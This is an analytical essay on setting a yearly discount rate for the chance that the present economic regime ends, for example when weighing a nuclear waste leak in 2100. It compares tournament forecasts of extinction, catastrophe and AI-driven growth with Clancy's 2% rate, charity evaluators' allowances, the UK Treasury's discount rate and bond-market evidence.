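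For this he needed the chance of leaving the regime by any route other than an engineered pandemic. Growth is one such route, and extinction from other causes is another. The XPT asked about extinction from all causes together, with a median of 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts. ("Extinction" here means a world population below 5,000.) To remove engineered pandemics from these totals, he assumes that the different causes of extinction are independent. Humanity then survives only if it escapes both kinds, so

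chance of no extinction = chance of no pandemic extinction × chance of no other extinction

which rearranges to

chance of other extinction = 1 − (1 − total) / (1 − pandemic)

Superforecasters put the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen at 0.1%, so their chance of extinction from other causes is 1 − 0.99/0.999, or 0.9%. Experts put the engineered-pathogen risk at 1%, which gives 1 − 0.94/0.99, or 5.1%. Clancy calls the result "non-biological" extinction, although it still includes natural pandemics.

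The pathogen figures come from separate surveys. Williams explains that the organisers kept these questions out of the team discussions because they feared that written arguments about how a pathogen might kill everyone would themselves be dangerous. They surveyed 89 superforecasters and 14 biorisk experts before the tournament, and 73 of the superforecasters and 7 of the experts afterwards. The 0.1% is the superforecasters' median answer before the tournament. Their median afterwards was 0.01%. Using that figure would raise the chance of other extinction from 0.9% to 0.99%, but the yearly rate would still round to the same number.

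### Why the probabilities add

Clancy assumes that extinction and transformative AI exclude each other. Extinct people cannot build AI, and he supposes that transformative AI would rule out extinction. If two events can't both happen, the chance that one or the other does is the sum of their chances. For superforecasters that is 0.9% + 2.75% = 3.65%, and the yearly rate is

1 − (1 − 0.0365)^(1/77) = 0.05%

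For experts the sum is 5.1% + 25% = 30.1%, and the rate is

1 − (1 − 0.301)^(1/77) = 0.46%

The second half of the assumption is doubtful. AI might make the world very rich for a few years and then destroy it, and a forecaster who expected this would include it in both answers. The sum would then count the end of the regime twice, though it ended only once, when growth took off. At the extreme, if every extinction followed a boom, the experts' chance of leaving the regime would be the 25% for growth, and the rate would be 0.37%. So the true figure lies between 0.37% and 0.46%. For superforecasters, the same reasoning gives 0.04% to 0.05%.

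Adding medians gives only a rough estimate of the total chance of leaving the regime. If one forecaster gives a 30% chance of extinction and none of explosive growth, a second gives the reverse, and a third gives zero to both, the median on each question is zero. The medians then add up to zero, even though two of the three forecasters see a 30% chance of leaving the regime. The experts' rate also combines forecasts from different groups. AI experts forecast growth, experts of all kinds forecast the total risk of extinction, and biorisk experts forecast the part due to pathogens. Clancy acknowledges this, and replies that experts in different fields had similar views on catastrophic risks.

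### Counting smaller disasters

A disaster could end the present regime without killing everyone, by knocking civilization, as Clancy puts it, "back to the stone age". The XPT had no question about that. Its closest question was about catastrophes, defined as events that kill at least 10% of humanity within five years. The median forecasts were 9.04% for superforecasters and 20% for experts. Removing catastrophes caused by engineered pathogens, which the two groups put at 0.85% and 4%, leaves 8.26% and 16.67%. Adding the chance of extreme growth brings the total chance of leaving the regime to 11.01% for superforecasters and 41.67% for experts.

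The table lists all four rates and the weight each would give to the 100 units of damage from the waste store that leaks in 2100.

| Forecasters | Disasters counted | Disaster | Growth | Total by 2100 | Yearly rate | Weight today of 100 units in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | Extinction | 0.9% | 2.75% | 3.65% | 0.05% | 96.4 |
| Superforecasters | Catastrophe | 8.26% | 2.75% | 11.01% | 0.15% | 89.5 |
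| Experts | Extinction | 5.1% | 25% | 30.1% | 0.46% | 71.1 |
| Experts | Catastrophe | 16.67% | 25% | 41.67% | 0.70% | 59.5 |

The lowest and highest of these rates are the ends of Clancy's range. His footnote 12 contains a misprint in the superforecasters' catastrophe calculation. It gives the yearly chance of staying in the regime as 99.54%, which is the experts' figure from the extinction version. The formula printed there, (100% − 11.01%)^(1/77), comes to 99.85%, and the main text is correct.

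He regards the catastrophe rates as too high, because losing a tenth of humanity probably wouldn't change civilization's course permanently. The Black Death would be a relevant case to examine, but the XPT doesn't help with it. Adding the probabilities is also harder to defend in the catastrophe version, because a world that lost 10% of its people in 2040 could still have an AI boom in 2080. If catastrophes and booms were independent, the experts' chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.8333 × 0.75, or 37.5%, and their rate would fall from 0.70% to 0.61%.

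The study of science can leave out engineered pandemics because its model counts their victims separately. A planner for the waste store has no separate count, and should include them by using the XPT's totals for all causes. The superforecasters' yearly rates then become 0.05% for extinction and 0.16% for catastrophe, and the experts' become 0.48% and 0.77%. Two of the four rates barely change, and none rises by more than about a tenth.

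### How much of the rate is growth?

The tournament's forecasts of growth alone give a yearly rate of 0.04% for superforecasters and 0.37% for experts. When the disaster is extinction, growth accounts for about three quarters of the superforecasters' total rate and four fifths of the experts'. When the disaster is catastrophe, growth accounts for only a quarter of the superforecasters' 0.15% and a little over half of the experts' 0.70%.

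Two planners who both discount for the end of the present regime may therefore be allowing for very different events. A planner who uses the superforecasters' 0.15% is mostly allowing for mass death, while one who uses the experts' 0.46% is mostly allowing for an economic boom. The experts' rate depends heavily on the few AI experts who answered the growth question in the tournament. Replacing their 25% forecast with the 5% from the follow-up survey, and leaving extinction at 5.1%, would cut the rate to 0.14%.

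## What range of yearly rates do these methods give?

The tournament gives four yearly rates: 0.05% and 0.15% from the superforecasters, and 0.46% and 0.70% from the experts. Clancy instead uses the geometric mean of the lowest and highest, about 0.2%. At that rate, there is about a 50% chance that the world will still look mostly like today's in 350 years. He thinks the range is probably too low. The organisers asked only about the years up to 2100, so it may be wrong to extend the answers over centuries. Also, catastrophe and extreme growth may not be the only ways for past trends to stop being useful.

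Only the second of these is a reason for a higher rate. A forecast that stops in 2100 is weak evidence about 2300, when the yearly chance of upheaval could just as easily be lower as higher. The figure Clancy chose instead depends mostly on a forecast that stops even earlier, in 2043.

### How Clancy reached 2%

Most of the 2% comes from the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Clancy's employer, Open Philanthropy, ran an essay contest on AI and assembled an internal panel for it. The panel members' estimates of the chance of AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%. Over the 20 years from 2023, the conversion formula gives

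1 − 0.90^(1/20) = 0.53% a year

for the lowest estimate, and

1 − 0.55^(1/20) = 2.94% a year

for the highest. Clancy uses 1.6%, which corresponds to a 27.5% chance by 2043, exactly halfway between 10% and 45%. The halfway point of a range is not the panel's average. If most of the members were near 10%, their average would be well below 27.5%, and the yearly rate would be closer to 0.5% than to 1.6%.

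Clancy adds 0.08% to this for extinction from causes other than AI. The figure comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, whose 2020 book *The Precipice* puts the total risk at one in six and the risk from unaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) at one in ten. Clancy subtracts the AI risk from the total to avoid counting it twice, which leaves one in 15.

Clancy describes these as chances of human extinction by 2100, but Ord's estimates are chances of an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years, so until about 2120. Ord uses "existential catastrophe" for anything that permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential, including extinction, a collapse from which civilization never recovers, or a tyranny that never ends. The wider definition suits Clancy's purpose better, because an unrecoverable collapse would end the present regime too.

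The longer period lowers the rate, since one in 15 over 100 years is only 0.07% a year. But subtracting the risks makes the remainder slightly too small if more than one of them could occur. Dividing the chances of survival instead, as Clancy did with the tournament's figures, gives a risk from other causes of 1 − (5/6)/(9/10), or 7.4%. Over 100 years that is 0.08% a year, so the two corrections cancel and his figure stays the same.

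A more awkward problem is that Clancy's one in 15 includes the risk from engineered pandemics, which Ord put at one in 30, or half the total. Clancy removed them from the tournament figures because his model counts them separately, but he left them in here. Without them, the 0.08% would be about 0.04%. They should stay in for the waste store.

The last part is 0.3% for a major break in economic trends. Clancy cites a paper by the economist Thomas Philippon, who found a large break in the 1930s in the trend of total factor productivity, which is roughly how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. Clancy treats this as the only such break since the industrial revolution, which he dates to 1700, and one break in about 300 years gives 0.3% a year.

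A rate estimated from one event is very uncertain. If the yearly chance is constant and one break happened in 323 years, a 95% confidence interval for that chance runs from about 0.01% to 1.7%. It is also unclear why such a break should count. Someone in 1900 who expected science to keep making people richer would have been right, whatever happened to the productivity trend in the 1930s. Under Mintz-Woo's conditions, a planner could not discount for an event that leaves a policy's benefits in place. If AI causes the next big break, the 1.6% already includes it.

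The three parts add up to 1.98%, which Clancy rounds to 2%. AI makes up four fifths of the total, so errors in the other two parts matter little. For example, dropping the economic break would leave about 1.7%. But replacing the 1.6% for AI with the ends of the panel's range would give totals of 0.9% and 3.3%. A cost 100 years away counts 40% as much as the same cost today at the lower rate, and 3% as much at the higher rate.

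### What "conservative" means here

Clancy calls 2% a conservative assumption. In his study, the danger of engineered pandemics from faster science can arrive before most of the benefits. A high discount rate therefore strengthens the case for pausing science, so if the benefits still outweigh the harms, the case against a pause is more convincing.

Fixing the nuclear waste store costs money now and prevents harm in 2100, so a high rate makes that harm look small. A planner who wanted to be careful about future people would start with a low rate and check whether the store was still worth fixing. The 2% rate's author called it conservative, but that is not a reason to use it for a long-run cost, where a lower rate is more cautious.

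The high rate also hides an odd feature of Clancy's wellbeing formula, as he acknowledges in a footnote. The formula values a year of healthy life at 2 units today and at more once people are richer. If income grows 1% a year, a year of life in 2100 would be worth about 2.74 units. Discounted at 2%, it counts as 0.61 units today, well below the value of a year of life now. Discounted at 0.05%, it counts as 2.64, so saving a richer person in 2100 would count as better than saving someone alive today. Anyone who uses a tournament rate in his model can expect this result and may want a different formula.

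### Davidson's two figures

Tom Davidson, then also at Open Philanthropy, estimated the probability of explosive growth directly in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). He gave about a 30% chance of a decade of growth above 30% a year before 2100. As a constant yearly rate over 79 years, this is 0.45%. If the whole decade must end by 2100, growth has to take off by 2090, and the rate is about 0.52%.

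Davidson's rate is close to the 0.46% from the tournament's experts, but it leaves out extinction, which theirs includes. Adding the experts' 5.1% for extinction to his 30% would bring his rate to 0.55%. He was also forecasting a much more extreme event. A decade of growth above 30% includes a year above 15%, so he must have given at least a 30% chance to the growth the tournament asked about, compared with the AI experts' median of 25%.

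A year later, in his report on the social returns to productivity, Davidson discounted future benefits at 0.2% a year. Clancy explains that the rate is low because there are no ethical reasons to care less about future people. Davidson's 0.2% is less than half the rate that his growth forecast implies. The two rates are compatible if the benefits of research outlast explosive growth, but a planner who thinks that growth would wipe out the benefits can't accept both.

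### What charity evaluators allow for

GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, discounts at 4% a year. Of that, 1.4 percentage points are for "temporal uncertainty", which covers the chance that a charity's expected benefits never appear because the structure of the economy changes, a catastrophe strikes or a country becomes politically unstable. The rest is mostly for rising incomes.

Clancy found the 1.4% in Rethink Priorities' *A review of GiveWell's discount rate* (2023), which looked for compelling reasons to change GiveWell's approach instead of working out a rate from scratch. He considers it close in spirit to his own rate but sees two differences. First, GiveWell allows only for events that stop the benefits, while he also wants to allow for a world in which nobody can tell what the benefits are. Second, GiveWell is probably thinking of risks in the places where its charities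 work. A civil war might ruin a health programme in one country without disturbing any global trend, so part of the 1.4% is unrelated to the kind of upheaval he has in mind.

*GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines*, a post from October 2022, argues that the allowance of 1.4% a year is too small for anyone who shares the views of many AI safety researchers on when transformative AI (TAI) will arrive. That rate implies about a 25% chance of any such upheaval within 20 years. If someone gives AGI a 27.5% chance of arriving by 2043 and thinks it would upset a charity's benefits, the risk from AGI alone exceeds that 25%, even before adding the risk of wars or coups. Someone who believes AGI might arrive without upsetting those benefits could keep the 1.4%.

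Sanjay Joshi, writing for the charity analysts SoGive, raised the allowance by 0.9 points to 2.3%, the highest of these figures apart from the top of the Open Philanthropy panel's range. He called it "non-resilient", meaning that further evidence could easily change it. GiveWell's total rate was still 4% in January 2026, when *Evaluation 1 (brief) of "A review of GiveWell's discount rate"* (2026) recommended 4.3% and noted "enormous uncertainty about the parameters". The Unjournal, which organises public reviews of research, had asked the evaluator and two others to assess the Rethink Priorities report. In *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, Kuruc, Jamison and colleagues (2026) record general agreement that GiveWell is right not to discount for time alone, but disagreement about how quickly extra income loses value and whether to discount health differently.

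### What the British government allows for

Until autumn 2026, the UK Treasury's 3.5% discount rate for money included 1% for a term, L, which the government described as an allowance for "catastrophic" and "systemic" risks that appraisals normally leave out. According to HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, catastrophic risks could include natural disasters with no direct connection to the project. The allowance for systemic risk is a small premium, included because most projects pay off best when incomes are already high and people need the benefits least.

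The University of York (2026) reports that the October 2026 update to HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013) cut the headline discount rate from 3.5% to 3%. It also reports that ministers accepted 15 of the 23 recommendations in Freeman and Groom's review in full and five in part. Freeman and Groom proposed the new 3% rate, which combines 2% for a project without risk and 1% for risk.

Freeman and Groom's 1% equals the old L, but it is a premium that applies only to benefits that rise and fall with the economy. They would set the premium at −0.5% for a pandemic preparedness programme, whose benefits are greatest when things go badly.

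A yearly chance of catastrophe can't be negative. If the Treasury adopted Freeman and Groom's reasoning as well as their total, its 1% no longer measures the same thing as Clancy's 2%. Anyone who wants to allow for the end of the present regime would then have to do so separately.

### The rates compared

Each weight in the table is the percentage of a cost's value left after 100 years of discounting at the listed rate alone. The GiveWell, SoGive and Green Book figures are parts of larger discount rates, so the weights under the full rates would be lower.

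| Source | Event counted | Probability and period | Yearly rate | Half-life (years) | Weight after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | Extinction, or a year of growth over 15% | 3.65% by 2100 | 0.05% | 1,390 | 95% |
| Tournament superforecasters | Death of 10% of humanity, or a year of growth over 15% | 11.01% by 2100 | 0.15% | 460 | 86% |
| Tournament experts | Extinction, or a year of growth over 15% | 30.1% by 2100 | 0.46% | 150 | 63% |
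| Tournament experts | Death of 10% of humanity, or a year of growth over 15% | 41.67% by 2100 | 0.70% | 99 | 50% |
| Davidson (2021) | A decade of growth over 30% a year | 30% by 2100 | 0.45% | 154 | 64% |
| Open Philanthropy panel, lowest | AGI | 10% by 2043 | 0.53% | 130 | 59% |
| Open Philanthropy panel, highest | AGI | 45% by 2043 | 2.94% | 23 | 5% |
| Clancy, adopted rate | AGI, other extinction, or an economic break | Sum of three yearly rates | 2% | 34 | 13% |
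| Stern Review (2006) | Human extinction | Set as a yearly rate | 0.1% | 693 | 90% |
| Davidson (2022) | None named; low for ethical reasons | Set as a yearly rate | 0.2% | 346 | 82% |
| GiveWell | Anything that stops a charity's expected benefits | Set as a yearly rate | 1.4% | 49 | 24% |
| SoGive (Joshi) | Catastrophic risks | Set as a yearly rate | 2.3% | 30 | 10% |
| Green Book, L until October 2026 | Catastrophic and systemic risk | Set as a yearly rate | 1% | 69 | 37% |

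### Why the rates differ so much

The highest rate in the table is almost 60 times the lowest, and much of that gap comes from which event is counted. Estimates that count only human extinction give low rates, regardless of who makes them. The superforecasters' 1% chance of extinction by 2100 works out to 0.01% a year, and the experts' 6% to 0.08%. Stern used 0.1%. Even Ord's one in six, which includes AI and covers more than extinction, comes to 0.18%.

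The rate depends nearly as much on who makes the forecast. In the tournament, experts and superforecasters answered the same questions about growth and extinction, and the experts' answers gave a rate more than nine times as high. Changing the formula or the starting year makes far less difference.

The different time periods explain a lot of the gap between the tournament's rate and Clancy's 2%. The tournament's AI experts gave extreme growth a 25% chance by 2100, or 0.37% a year. Clancy gives AGI nearly the same chance, 27.5%, but by 2043, so his yearly rate for AI is 1.6%.

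The two forecasts can be consistent, though. If the chance of AGI arriving stayed at 1.6% a year, there would be a 71% chance of having it by 2100. Someone who accepted that could still put the chance of extreme growth at only 25% if they thought AGI had about a one-in-three chance of causing it. Most of the economists the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed would consider even one in three too high, since they expected modest growth from very capable machines.

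Whether to count AGI or growth depends on what is being valued. Clancy was valuing research, so he had a good reason to count AGI. It could make today's research obsolete by doing it faster, even if factories and power plants took decades to catch up. AGI is a much weaker reason to ignore a leak of nuclear waste, because people in 2100 could have AGI and an economy growing at 3% a year and still have contaminated groundwater.

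Adding other possible breaks can only push a rate up. Clancy's 0.3% for an economic break is small beside his allowance for AI, but it is six times the superforecasters' entire 0.05%. A planner could also keep going, adding a yearly chance of world war, of a new religion or of something nobody has thought of, and each addition would sound reasonable. Under the test from the climate debate, an event belongs in the rate only if it would wipe out the effect that the planner is valuing. A break in productivity growth would not stop the waste from leaking, so the 0.3% should come out of the rate for the waste store.

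## How far can the underlying forecasts be trusted?

Without the economic break, nearly all of what remains of Clancy's 2% comes from a guess about when AGI will arrive. In three of the tournament's four rates, more than half comes from a guess about economic growth. Either guess could mislead a planner even if the forecasters were skilled, because the planner wants to know whether a policy will still have its expected effects, and AGI and a year of fast growth are only proxies for that.

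### One year of 15% growth

The tournament's question compares output with its earlier peak, so a recovery from a slump doesn't count. If a war cut output from 100 to 70 and rebuilding brought it back to 90 a year later, output would have grown by 29%, but the answer would still be no.

A brief spurt of growth would be enough to fulfil the forecast. The world economy has never had one that large, though Erdil and Besiroglu point out that China kept up growth of around 10% a year while it was catching up with richer countries, and that single years of about 15% also have precedents. If world output grew by 15% once and then went back to 3% a year, it would be less than four years ahead of its old path, and most plans for a flood barrier or a waste store would still make sense.

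The speed at which AI spreads could decide whether the same transformation passes the threshold. Suppose machines take over all tasks except a fraction f, produce as much as anyone wants of those, and leave every worker free to do the rest. In a model that Erdil and Besiroglu use, output then rises by a factor of

f^(−1/(1−σ))

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily the product of one task can replace the product of another. With σ at 1/3, which they consider pessimistic, and a quarter of tasks left to people, output rises eightfold. If machines took over the same number of tasks each year for 30 years, growth from this source would be 3.9% in the first year and 15.4% in the last, because the freed workers crowd into fewer and fewer tasks. The world would pass the tournament's threshold in the final year only. If the process took 35 years, growth would peak at 13% and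 never pass it. People would end up eight times richer either way.

The threshold also misses slower changes that would make past trends useless. Growth of 7% a year for 50 years would make the world 29 times richer with no year above 15%. Some changes might not appear in output at all. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a world where people keep insisting on human teachers, therapists and performers, which would hold down measured growth. AI could still transform military power and the physical environment in that world. A forecaster who expected this could answer no to the growth question and still expect the present regime, in Clancy's sense, to end soon.

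### AGI without explosive growth

Clancy's 1.6% a year is the chance that AGI arrives, whatever happens to growth. Erdil and Besiroglu think explosive growth, which they define as output 30% above that of any earlier year, is about as likely as not if AGI arrives this century. Halving Clancy's 27.5% chance of AGI by 2043 gives a 13.75% chance of explosive growth by then, or 0.74% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu call any probability below 20% unreasonably low. At 20%, the chance of explosive growth by 2043 would be 5.5%, or 0.28% a year.

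Clancy's own probability is at or below that limit. *The Great Inflection*, a 2023 debate between Clancy and Besiroglu, defines explosive growth as at least ten times the average rate of the past century, sustained for at least a decade. That is about 20% a year, enough to make people six times richer in ten years. Assuming AI can do most or all human work, Besiroglu gave such growth a 65% chance. Clancy gave it 10% to 20%, depending on his mood, with most of that probability near the low end of "explosive".

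Together, Clancy's two opinions imply a 2.75% to 5.5% chance of AI-driven explosive growth by 2043, or 0.14% to 0.28% a year. His figure of 1.6% a year is consistent with this because he was valuing research, which AGI could overtake without causing explosive growth. But a planner who uses 1.6% to allow for explosive growth is using a rate more than five times as high as Clancy's views support.

### Clancy's reasons for doubt

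Clancy's doubt comes partly from the history of computing. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that machines have become perhaps a million or a billion times more powerful at the tasks they can do, yet economic growth has not noticeably sped up. Like Jones, he concluded that the tasks left to people limit how fast the economy grows. In the debate he added that a 100-million-fold rise in the computation used to train AI over a decade had not raised growth either. Besiroglu replied that earlier machines each automated a small piece of production, and engineers had to redesign factories around them. He said AI that can do whatever a person can do might take over many tasks at once, with much less redesign.

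Clancy also compares AI with the existing technology that poor countries can copy. If 100 billion digital scientists gave us the blueprints for the next 50 years of technology, we would be in a similar position to the many countries that are about 50 years behind the United States. Those countries could copy US technology now and pay for it with foreign loans. The most successful of them grew at about 10% a year. Countries that reached 20% were nearly always small ones that had found oil or some other resource.

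The interviewer suggested that Tom Davidson would probably reply that AI systems would work on removing whatever was slowing growth. Clancy answered that people already have strong incentives to solve many hard problems and often fail. His comparison with developing countries is persuasive about blueprints, which do little for a country that can't use them, but less so about AI that could also run ministries and build factories, because no developing country has ever imported such a workforce.

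Besiroglu had answers to several of the specific obstacles. If rocket tests take too long, engineers can launch dozens of designs at once instead of one a year. If regulators restrict AI, they will have to restrict more and more people, because the cost of training a given system falls by about 60% a year. At that pace it falls by a factor of almost 10,000 in a decade, so hobbyists could afford today's largest projects. Clancy thought these answers were speculative and missed his point that hundreds of small delays add up. Crops need time to grow, drug trials need time to run, and plumbers need licences. Industries without such delays might automate very quickly, but their products would then become cheap and make up little of the economy.

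Growth sped up roughly tenfold after the industrial revolution, which gives Besiroglu some support. But Clancy checked estimates for 1200 to 1600 and found that growth had already reached industrial-revolution rates in about a third of the years, sometimes averaging that for 30 years at a time, before wars and other setbacks undid the gains. On this reading, the industrial revolution made permanent a rate of growth that economies had already reached temporarily. No large economy today grows at 20% even briefly, so the predicted jump would be a bigger break with experience than the earlier one.

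Much of the disagreement is about how long the growth would take. An eightfold rise in output over ten years is growth of 23% a year, but over 50 years it is 4% a year. Clancy said that rapid adoption of AI across many industries would change his mind, and so would a fall in the size of scientific teams, which have been growing for decades. Erdil and Besiroglu have become more confident. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is still 30 years away* describes them as "convinced" that explosive growth will come, though they expect AGI no earlier than 2045. By the time of that episode they had founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they have a financial stake in the answer.

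### Superforecasters against themselves

In the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 2.75% chance of a year above the 15% threshold by 2100. In the survey that followed, the median superforecaster gave a 3.75% chance of such a year by 2070. These figures cannot both be right, because the period to 2100 includes the period to 2070 and so must have at least as high a probability.

The two medians come from different sets of people, so no individual need have contradicted themselves. The wording may also have affected the answers, since the survey presented the event as a definition of "transformative AI", which perhaps made people think harder about AI than a question about world output did. And someone who answers 2% or 4% may only mean "very unlikely".

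The discount rate depends directly on the forecast probability. A 3.75% chance over the 47 years to 2070 is 0.08% a year, about twice the 0.04% from the tournament. With the superforecasters' chance of extinction included, the total rate rises from 0.05% to 0.09%. This makes little difference for the waste store, since 100 units of damage in 2100 would count as 93 today instead of 96. Over a thousand years the effect is large, with the weight on a cost falling from about 61% to 39%.

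The survey also asked about AGI, defined as AI that can cheaply replace human labour or transform the world as profoundly as that would. The median superforecaster gave this a 13% chance by 2070. Dividing 3.75% by 13% suggests that superforecasters thought AGI had about a 29% chance of causing a year of extreme growth. The ratio of two medians is a crude measure, but 29% is above Clancy's 10% to 20%, even allowing for his stricter definition of explosive growth. The superforecasters' low rate therefore seems to come more from doubts that AGI will arrive than from doubts about its economic effects.

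Their forecasts about computing were even harder to reconcile with 3.75%. The organisers fed the superforecasters' predictions about hardware prices, spending and software efficiency into a model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates when developers will be able to afford the computation needed to train transformative AI. The model gave about a 35% chance by 2070, or 0.9% a year. Superforecasters who rejected Cotra's estimate of the computation needed could reject the 35% without contradicting themselves. Still, the two methods give annual rates that differ by a factor of eleven, though both rely on the same people's opinions.

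Other skilled forecasters also disagree with the tournament's superforecasters. Samotsvety, a forecasting group, gave a 25% chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100, provided no catastrophe came first. The superforecasters gave only a 2.13% chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by then. The events differ, and only 13 people took part in Samotsvety's forecast, but people with good records on short-run questions evidently still disagree about AI.

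### The record so far

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports scores for the 38 tournament questions whose outcomes were known by the second half of 2025. Both groups had underestimated AI, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
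|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On average, the experts gave the actual results two and a half times as much probability as the other group did. A planner who trusted the two groups equally in 2022 would have put the chance of extreme growth by 2100 at 13.9%, or 0.19% a year. Giving the experts two and a half times as much weight now would raise the chance to 18.6% and the annual rate to 0.27%. Treating the four results as independent evidence would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but all four reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than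 to four.

Even the smaller adjustment assumes that people who forecast test scores well also forecast growth well, and the tournament gives little support for that. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology, where both groups were too optimistic. The experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The Institute also found no significant link between people's short-run accuracy and their views on long-run risks.

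Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. Forecasts of explosive growth are hard to judge by past accuracy for the same reason, since a rule that predicts ordinary growth every year would have an excellent record until explosive growth began.

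More recent comparisons show a similar pattern for AI. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. Experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies reached $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a mathematical problem of the stature of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

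Todd was grading his own forecasts as well as other people's, and he had argued in 2025 that AGI might well come by 2030. But he reports his misses, including the 7% chance he gave AI of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey that did better, with median forecasts that were mostly close. Respondents expected a top score of 40% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, and the best result was 40.7%. Their one large miss, on the Cybench test, was again too low, by 20 percentage points.

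### From test scores to growth in 2100

Forecasters have so far been right about growth. Todd notes that most of them, himself included, expected AI to have no large effect on output or employment by now, and it has had none. The $100 billion that surprised the superforecasters is less than a thousandth of world output. Adoption is still low but has also beaten expectations. People used AI for 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, when most forecasters had expected 4%. This is weak evidence against Clancy's view that adoption will be slow.

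The misses on AI are good evidence that AGI will come sooner than superforecasters thought in 2022, but weak evidence about what it will do to the economy. Even an earlier arrival date has limited bearing on forecasts for 2100. Someone who already believed that AGI would arrive by 2070 learns nothing about 2100 from a new date of 2040. The new date matters most to people who doubted that AGI would arrive this century at all. Many superforecasters must have been among them, since they put the chance of AGI by 2070 at only 13%.

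If superforecasters became certain of AGI this century and still gave it a 29% chance of causing extreme growth, their forecast for 2100 would rise from 2.75% to 29%. Their yearly rate would then be roughly 0.44%, slightly above the AI experts' 0.37%. This is an upper limit, because few people are certain of AGI. But it suggests that the tournament's tenfold disagreement about growth was largely a disagreement about AI, where the superforecasters have had a worse record than the experts.

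### Newer forecasts of growth

Economists disagree at least as much as forecasters do. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) contrasts Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 2% in total to American output over ten years, with researchers who consider growth above 30% a year plausible. If Acemoglu is right, a year of 15% growth is almost impossible, so the growth part of the discount rate would be close to zero. Potlogea and Ho's model of automation produced surges in growth more easily than they had expected.

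The Forecasting Research Institute's survey of economists is harder to convert into a yearly rate, because the economists gave growth rates rather than the probability of passing a threshold. Even with extremely capable AI by 2030, the top of the economists' range for 2050 was 7%, less than half of what the tournament's question requires. This suggests a yearly rate closer to the superforecasters' than to the AI experts', but it doesn't rule out extreme growth in the 50 years after 2050.

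Some of the forecasts are conditional on AGI arriving, so we also need the chance that it arrives. Besiroglu put that at about 80% this century. The table uses his estimate for all the conditional forecasts and counts time from 2023.

| Forecast | Growth threshold | Chance by the deadline | Yearly rate for growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, tournament | 15% in one year | 2.75% by 2100 | 0.04% |
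| Superforecasters, later survey | 15% in one year | 3.75% by 2070 | 0.08% |
| Clancy, 10% to 20% given AGI | About 20% a year for a decade | 8% to 16% by 2100 | 0.11% to 0.23% |
| AI experts, tournament | 15% in one year | 25% by 2100 | 0.37% |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, about 50% given AGI | 30% in one year | 40% by 2100 | 0.66% |
| Besiroglu, 65% given AGI | About 20% a year for a decade | 52% by 2100 | 0.95% |

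Erdil and Besiroglu also describe the odds of explosive growth this century as about even without conditioning on AGI. Taken literally, that matches their conditional forecast only if AGI is certain to arrive. An unconditional 50% would give a rate of 0.90% a year instead of 0.66%. The table's highest rates are for the most extreme events. A single year of 15% growth is at least as likely as a decade of 20% growth, so Clancy's and Besiroglu's rates would be somewhat higher if measured against the tournament's threshold.

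The Institute's June 2026 forecasts of AI timelines don't belong in this table because they concern AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and they assume that it arrives this century. On that assumption, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The expert date implies a 50% chance by 2050 only if arrival this century is certain. If the chance of arrival this century is 80%, the chance by 2050 is 40%, or 2.1% a year from 2026. If it is 50%, the chance by 2050 is 25%, or 1.2% a year. Both rates are for the arrival of capable AI, so a planner who cares about growth would still have to multiply the probabilities by the chance that such AI causes growth.

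### What bond markets expect

Investors who lend money for 30 years have a stake in these questions, and their opinions affect prices. In a January 2023 essay, *AGI and the EMH*, the economists Basil Halperin, J. Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow argued that investors did not expect transformative AI within 30 years, whether it turned out well or badly. (EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the theory that prices reflect what investors know.) Their evidence was the real interest rate, the return on a loan after inflation.

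The argument follows from the Ramsey rule. People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have little reason to save, because an extra pound will be worth less to them then, and people who expect to be dead by then have even less reason. Both groups would rather spend or borrow now, so borrowers have to offer a higher return to attract savers. Halperin and his colleagues supported this with data from several countries, where long-term real rates have tended to be higher when people expected faster growth.

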